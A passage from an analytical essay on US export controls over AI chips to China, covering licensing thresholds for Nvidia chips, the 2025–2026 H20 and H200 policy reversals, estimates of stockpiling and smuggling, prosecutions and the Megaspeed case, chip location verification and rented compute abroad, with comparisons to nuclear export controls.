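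China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023, shortly after the Netherlands and Japan issued export rules for chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it started requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan stopped production within weeks.

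That October, China announced much wider controls, which closely resembled the American rules on foreign products. They would have covered products made abroad with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, with case-by-case review for advanced chipmaking. In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China had therefore used one chokepoint to loosen controls on another, which no target of the NSG had managed on that scale.

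China's leverage over rare earths may not last. Like uranium in 1945, rare-earth ore exists in many countries, and China's advantage is mostly in processing it cheaply. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan paid for mining and refining elsewhere and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90 percent to around 60 percent over the next decade. Building a new refinery takes years rather than decades, but until enough are built, China can respond to each new round of chip controls by restricting rare-earth exports.

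China can also put pressure on the weaker members of the coalition. Dylan suggests that the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government deal with such pressure, because the Dutch could tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice.

### Fewer vetoes, but more expensive ones

Coordination should be easier when there are few supplier states, because there are fewer governments to persuade. But if only two countries make a product, either can defeat an export control on it by continuing to sell.

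A buyer needs only one willing seller, so any country that can make an item can undermine a control on it, whether or not that country has a formal veto. Suppose each supplier has a 90 percent chance of keeping to a control for ten years, and they decide independently. With two suppliers, roughly the position for immersion lithography, the chance that both keep to it is 0.9², or 81 percent. The chance falls to 59 percent for the five countries that Britain believed were making inverters in 1978, and to 31 percent if the six possible makers are included. The 90 percent is invented, and real governments do not decide independently, because they watch one another, as West Germany watched France. Still, a control has fewer ways to fail when fewer countries can supply the item.

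However, each remaining veto is harder to overcome. Refusing one order of inverters was a small loss for an industrial company with many other customers. A full ban on immersion lithography machines would mostly hurt a single company and its home country, the Netherlands, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist.

France was in a similar position in 1975 and got almost everything it wanted. American officials noticed that France relied on the United States for highly enriched uranium, but Kissinger chose to reassure the French instead of threatening them. The Dutch have had a weaker position because the United States can regulate ASML's exports directly through the American parts and technology in its machines. If Congress passes the MATCH Act and the Netherlands refuses to adopt matching controls, Washington will likely take over the licensing of Dutch machines again, as it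 did for two models in October 2023.

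## Legal sales of chips to China

A chokepoint restrains a buyer only while the supplier refuses to sell. The United States has had firm control over advanced AI chips since 2022, but for most of that time it has let Nvidia sell some chips to China. Almost every year, US officials have changed which chips need an export license.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Fast chips with fast links to other chips need a license | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
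| October 2023 | Link speed no longer counts | Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a license | Memory inside permitted chips still gets through |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license | Sales stop |
| August 2025 | The government licenses the H20 for 15 percent of the revenue | China discourages companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | The government considers licenses for the faster H200 | China lets in few of them |
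| November 2026 | A new rule restricts chips for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia says it has stopped its licensed sales to China |

### How a threshold works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

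A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Arithmetic on longer numbers needs more circuitry, so this multiplication puts 8-bit and 16-bit speeds on one scale. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

The 2022 US export rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its links to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip as the A800, then did much the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both modified chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. Slower links hinder large training runs, but the Chinese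 company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later the bureau dropped link speed from the test, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explained. It added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so that a designer couldn't escape the limit by splitting one big processor into several small ones. The law firm Wiley went through the new numbers in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). In simplified form, the rule covered a data-center chip if it met any of these conditions:

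- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2

The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 square millimeters:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The chip meets none of the three conditions, though it falls only 32 points short of the second. It would have needed a license if it had performed 300 trillion operations a second.

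Neither test considered memory, whose speed makes the H20 much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed, according to the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control applies to HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A stack of HBM3, a generation older than HBM4, delivers 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimeters, or nearly 7 per square millimeter. Chinese buyers face a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse licenses by default, though Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls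 on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an exception for some memory with lower bandwidth density.

The restrictions on exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China mainly hurt Chinese companies that design their own AI chips. They didn't apply to memory already packaged with a permitted processor, so Chinese buyers could legally get 96 gigabytes of HBM with every H20.

### From the H20 to the H200

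In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export license, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. By July the administration had changed its position, and in August it began issuing licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue from the chip's sales in China.

By then China's government no longer wanted the H20, at least officially. Its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and urged Chinese firms to buy alternatives. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

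On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200 and its AMD counterpart, the MI325X, for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's.

The rule that followed, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits:

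| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The MI325X is under the limit by less than half a percent, which suggests that officials chose which products to allow before setting the limit. Only chips already on sale in the United States qualify, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit under the limit, as it has done before.

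The other conditions are fairly demanding as written. An exporter has to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, and total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The policy's relaxed terms cover only exports from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, even though the United States could more easily check on chips there.

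TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China must first pass through the United States so that the government can charge a 25 percent import tariff. The US probably uses this route because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### How many chips China took

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports.

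These figures are hard to combine because they variously count companies, dollars and chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, or roughly 10,000 for each of eight companies. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price. Nvidia can't have counted most of them in that quarter's sales, so either it booked them at other times or the Hong Kong estimate is too high.

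An H200 is one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimated that China had 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Another 80,000 would add about 7 percent to that total, and the chips in Hong Kong would add another 54 percent. If the reports are right, the Chinese government blocked far more computing power in 2026 than American licensing officials let in.

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to explaining it when he spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

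### The case for selling

The simplest argument for selling chips to China is that the revenue lets American companies spend more on their next chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. But this argument is weak during a shortage, because each H200 uses memory that could go into a newer chip for another customer, so sales to China partly replace other sales.

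One argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers, less money and less feedback if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia. Huang told an interviewer in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, also defended the H200 decision as a way to strengthen the American technology "ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

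Concern about substitutes dates from the start of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that whether to sell chips to China depends on the speed of AI progress. If AI that far outperforms humans is a few years away, delaying China could give the United States a permanent lead, and a blockade might be justified. If such AI is further off, controls only give Chinese suppliers the top end of the world's largest chip market. The essay, published in February, favored selling on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued.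 AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the same reasoning now supports tighter controls.

### Can a seller keep a buyer dependent?

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was handing away its advantage. The chips add to China's computing power as soon as they are running, and Nvidia can't take them back. Any dependence they create would benefit the United States later, if at all, and China can end it when its own chips are good enough.

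China's behavior is the best evidence for both sides. Companies there badly need computing power, yet Beijing has held up hundreds of thousands of chips that it could have had. Within days of Trump's December 2025 announcement, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy (2026) recalled in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Beijing evidently agrees with Huang that American chips hold back Chinese ones, or it would have less reason to refuse them. But because the Chinese government understands this effect, the strategy of selling it chips is unlikely to work. It can decide how many to take, perhaps enough to relieve the worst shortages but too few to ruin Huawei's market.

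Analysts in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times have argued that American restrictions speed up the move to domestic chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes one who says Huawei and Cambricon processors can already do much of the computing needed to run models. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that its controls backfire, which makes it more telling that another analyst in the same article accepts that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", partly because large training clusters cost so much. The article also cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap through 2027.

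Selling chips to China therefore seems to have a fairly certain downside and a doubtful benefit, at least for chips as good as the H200. The case for selling is stronger for chips only slightly better than China's own, since they add little computing power and still compete with Huawei's.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that reversals in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

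### The dispute of November 2026

Huang, who had been the most influential advocate of selling chips to China, resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. The cloud company was under scrutiny for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, said the revelations had called the case for selling into question and pushed policy toward tighter controls.

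Huang's conduct mattered a great deal politically because it exposed a split within the administration, though it has no bearing on whether sales keep China dependent. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that when the Commerce Department issued the rule on overseas data centers on November 16, the department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and that Commerce had not. Trump described one side as wanting to be friendly with China and the other as wanting "a blowup", and called both views acceptable.

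The board reinstated Huang on November 23 after hearing from senior US officials, and Nvidia set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. On December 1, Huang gave Congress a statement arguing against tighter controls, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Congress was moving toward tighter controls. At a Senate hearing two days later, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The White House economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had also promised stricter procedures for selling the next generation of chips. But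 the January rule appears to remain in force, so Nvidia and the two governments could later restart the trade.

### Nuclear exporters had the same temptation

In the 1970s West Germany won an order from Brazil for up to eight reactors, partly by offering enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American company Westinghouse couldn't match the offer because the US government wouldn't allow it. Most of the money was in the reactors, so suppliers could later agree to hold back the dangerous enrichment and reprocessing technology and still keep their main business. Nvidia can't do the same, because its most profitable products are the ones the controls are meant to stop.

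France and other governments also had a financial interest in nuclear exports because they owned much of their countries' nuclear industries. The United States now has a smaller financial interest in chip exports. Its 25% share of $2.4 billion in sales over three months is $600 million, which it receives only if it approves the sales.

Nuclear suppliers also hoped their buyers would stay dependent on them, and they had better reason to, because a reactor needs fuel for decades while a chip keeps working without further supplies from Nvidia. But after the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, France took over in the early 1980s.

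Nuclear exporters' best excuse for a sale was that a foreign competitor would otherwise make it. Nvidia is in a different position because AMD is also American, and US rules cover TSMC's production of both companies' best chips. Chinese companies are the only rivals that could take over the Chinese market, but for now their chips are slower and they can't make enough of them.

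## Stockpiling and smuggling

Until Chinese companies can make enough chips themselves, buyers in China who want hardware that the United States won't license must use what they bought before the rules took effect or buy from smugglers.

### Buying before the deadline

Stockpiling chips works only if they arrive before export restrictions take effect. By August 2023, four Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but only about a fifth was due for delivery that year, and the United States tightened its rule in October. Chinese buyers did better with Nvidia's H20, importing almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is nearly 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each.

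Huawei also built up a large stock of parts. US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 analysts who took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. It appeared to match a die that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. US officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC through intermediaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million.

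Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so 2 million dies are enough for at most a million processors. On paper, each processor does about three-quarters as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so the whole stock equals up to 760,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which shows how much a buyer can gain by deceiving one maker of a product that has so few.

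Chinese companies had also been buying large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted its export in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Each of Huawei's 910C AI chips uses eight stacks.

| Stock in China | Estimated size | What it can supply | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20s | 1.5 million chips | 220,000 H100-equivalents | Several years of use |
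| TSMC dies | 2 to 2.9 million | 1 to 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs | 15 to 22 months |
| HBM | 13 million stacks | 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs | 2 years |
| Immersion lithography machines | about 343 | New chips every year | Decades, with spare parts |

The figures for dies and memory assume that Huawei makes 800,000 of these processors a year and ruins none in packaging. Huawei was already using both stocks in 2024, so if the estimates are right, it should have little of either left by the end of 2026, and Chinese factories would then have to replace both. The lithography machines are the most valuable stock because only they produce more chips.

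### Why chips lose their value

Fissile material keeps almost indefinitely. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium from 1965 is still enough for a bomb. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, but plutonium needs some upkeep because one of its other isotopes decays within decades into americium, which makes the material harder to handle.

Chips wear out much faster than nuclear material. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would have a fault each year, although many could probably be used again after a restart or repair.

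A stock of chips loses value mostly because everyone else keeps buying better ones:

share of world computing power after *t* years = share now ÷ gᵗ

Here *g* is the factor by which the world's total grows each year. If the total doubles annually, a stockpile's share of it falls from 3 percent to less than 0.4 percent in three years. Older chips also cost more to run. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, uses nearly three times as much electricity per 8-bit operation as its B200.

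Stockpiled chips become outdated, which gives chip controls an advantage over nuclear controls. A government that stops selling chips can expect the buyer's earlier purchases to matter less every year, whereas a country that has acquired highly enriched uranium can keep it until it decides to build a bomb. The advantage is smaller if the buyer only wants a fixed capability, because an old chip can still do everything it did when it was new.

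### Estimating the smuggling

Large-scale smuggling of AI chips seems to have started after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. In *Written Testimony*, Allen told a US House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before the rules changed. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

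Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated the total for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Their estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. They modeled two main routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, real cloud companies buy large quantities from server makers and pass on a portion. The researchers ran the model many times, varying the number of companies and the size of their orders.

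They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised quantities implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is close to the model's median, but the researchers thought the listings were probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same ones.

Epoch AI's later estimate is higher and covers both 2024 and 2025. Its researchers approached the question from both ends of the trade. On the export side, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have said went missing or were diverted, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted this for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

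total smuggled = amount alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the alleged amount reached China and a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, the total is 564,000. If only a tenth comes to light, the total is 1.4 million, and if 60 percent does, it is 235,000. The estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch's central figure of about 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no strong reason to think chip smuggling is detected equally often.

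Epoch also estimated the trade from the sellers' end, multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. This estimate is even more uncertain. The model for 2024 allows for roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips.

The export method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the sales method about 700,000. This closeness is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway, and the two methods share some evidence. Epoch's combined estimate appears below with two others, one from CNAS and one from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS model. Brackets show 90 percent intervals.

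| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch's figures are higher partly because it assumes smugglers moved newer, faster chips. Its median estimate of about 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, China would have got more AI computing power from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

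Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia but much less reason to do so in China, where selling these chips is legal. At the conversion rate Epoch used for one large case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as when two countries record the same goods under different categories or countries of origin.

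None of these estimates includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What prosecutors have alleged

In November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations since the start of the second Trump administration. The largest case involves servers from the American company Super Micro Computer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending it would use them itself, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

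The defendants are a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company. They say the defendants deceived its compliance staff by setting up thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse, and later tried to use some of them to get past a US government inspection.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when the indictment became public.

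Two other American cases each involve more than $100 million. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the owner of a small technology company of using false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case from December 2025 in which a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty. He and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

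Headline values like these can exaggerate how many chips reached China. In the Texas case, Epoch counts only 1,776, based on the plea agreement. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the headline figure.

Other governments have brought cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million. By July 2026, prosecutors had added fraud and money-laundering charges, and the case covered four people and four companies (Hsiao 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that a Chinese national faced charges in November over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

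In most of these schemes, a company in a permitted country bought the servers, and someone then sent them on under a false description. A. Q. Khan's network worked in much the same way, but it shipped parts for a plant that still had to be assembled, whereas a smuggled AI server arrives ready to use.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of the Nvidia scandal, has not yet led to any public charges. The company was formerly the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. US officials began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to it, and American and Singaporean officers inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The US Justice Department has since taken charge of a criminal investigation.

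The suspicion rests partly on a simple subtraction, much like the one nuclear inspectors use:

missing = received − shipped out − still present

Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's staff found servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed legally sent none elsewhere, about 50,000 would be missing. Epoch estimates that these equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power, more than a third of the total in its list of allegations.

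But the two counts may not cover the same dates or sites, and some chips could have been in storage or on their way to a data center. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off. Other suppliers could have kept selling to Megaspeed, and the finding doesn't show where the hardware went next.

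Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On November 12, 2026, it said it had hired an American law firm to count its processors and review its compliance (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). A full count could settle much of the question, though people may doubt the result if Megaspeed is paying for it.

On November 23 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its export blacklist. American suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). It did not say any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's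 *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Looking for chips at a border

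Plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays that a detector at a port can pick up. Highly enriched uranium is harder to find because its radiation is much weaker and shielding can hide it. Still, an officer who finds it knows at once that something is wrong. Chips emit no radiation, and an AI server looks much like any other computer equipment on an X-ray. Whether the shipment is legal depends on the exact model and the final buyer, and the paperwork may be false about both.

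The larger quantities involved in chip smuggling partly make up for this. One bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes up about 1.5 liters. Servers containing 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes and would fill roughly 15 large cargo planes. But smugglers can split them into smaller shipments, and a few pallets of servers would be nothing unusual at an Asian freight hub.

Known nuclear trafficking has involved much smaller quantities. Governments have reported more than 4,000 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database since 1993, but only around 350 were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. Most did not involve weapons material. The largest seizures of highly enriched uranium, in Russia and the Czech Republic in 1994, were around 3 kg each, about a ninth of what a simple bomb would need. By most counts, all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium seized since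 the early 1990s comes to around 20 kg.

The world has about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so even if all the seized material had been uranium, it would amount to less than 0.002 percent of the total. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips account for 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers only seizures and the second is meant to include undetected smuggling. But if traffickers had moved a hundred times as much uranium as the authorities seized, the share would still be under 0.2 percent. Even a low rate of nuclear leakage is a concern, however, because a bomb program needs only a tiny share of the world's supply.

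Nuclear plants also keep much better records, although a plant that handles tonnes of powder and liquid can never measure it all exactly. Chips should be easier to account for, since each is a separate object with its own serial number, but no international body keeps a register of them or sends inspectors to count them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has about a dozen export control officers abroad. In the mid-2020s, one officer covered most of Southeast Asia. The IAEA, by comparison, has a few hundred inspectors. CNAS calculated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Its researchers wanted Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and to reward people who report violations. They also suggested requiring companies to notify the bureau whenever a controlled chip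 is exported or changes hands.

In November 2026 the United States tried to make diversion harder by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Officials judged that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). AsiaOne reports that American companies' own data centers there are exempt. Licensing lets officials review the buyer before the chips leave, but smugglers can move to countries not on the list.

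### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors would be harder to fool with replicas if they could get an answer from each chip. Location verification works this way, and CNAS recommended that chip designers add it through software. The check relies on the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
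3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 750 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is probably much closer than the limit.

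A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, unless someone has copied the chip's secret key. A slow reply is evidence of very little, because either distance or a congested network could cause it. The system needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips, especially in places such as northern Vietnam, where a data center could be near the Chinese border.

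A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply. If owners had to verify their chips every month, say, officials could investigate any that didn't reply, though some of these would be broken or in storage. The checks could show when smuggled chips disappeared and from which buyer, but wouldn't bring them back. A count of missing chips would also replace some of the guesswork in the smuggling estimates. Chips that smugglers have already moved into China may never get the verification software.

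Location checks also do not identify who is using a chip. A processor in Malaysia can pass every check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet.

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill would require location verification on advanced chips within six months of becoming law and would require exporters to report diverted chips. Nvidia opposes mandatory tracking or remote shutdown features, which it says would create security weaknesses. In December 2025, however, it said it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location partly from network delays. Honest owners could use the software to show that they still have their chips, but smugglers could choose not to install it.

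Compulsory checks could also put off some legitimate buyers. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Companies in other countries may also worry about a chip that reports to an American server. They might be reassured if a neutral operator ran the servers, and the software could reveal only whether a chip is outside China. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

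## Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips without owning them or bringing them into China. It can rent a few thousand in a Malaysian data center, send its data there and download the finished model. This was mostly legal until November 2026.

### Why export law missed it

Export law developed to control things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical knowledge. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not fall under US export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. Even letting a foreigner use software on an American server did not count as an export, provided that they couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology.

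That was mostly harmless when few people rented computing power on a scale that mattered to national security. It became a large gap once the United States started restricting AI chips. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. An exporter therefore needed a license to sell ByteDance servers for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same servers without a license and rent them to ByteDance.

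Like a company that rents out chips, Urenco sells a service and keeps its machines. But the enriched uranium leaves its plant in a heavy steel cylinder, and a government can refuse to let the cylinder out of the country. It is harder for a government to stop a trained model, which leaves the data center as a file.

### What Chinese companies have rented

Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, who have described a handful of deals in detail. The Financial Times reported Tencent's deal, and the Wall Street Journal reported the other four in the table below.

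| Reported | Data center | Customer | Chips |
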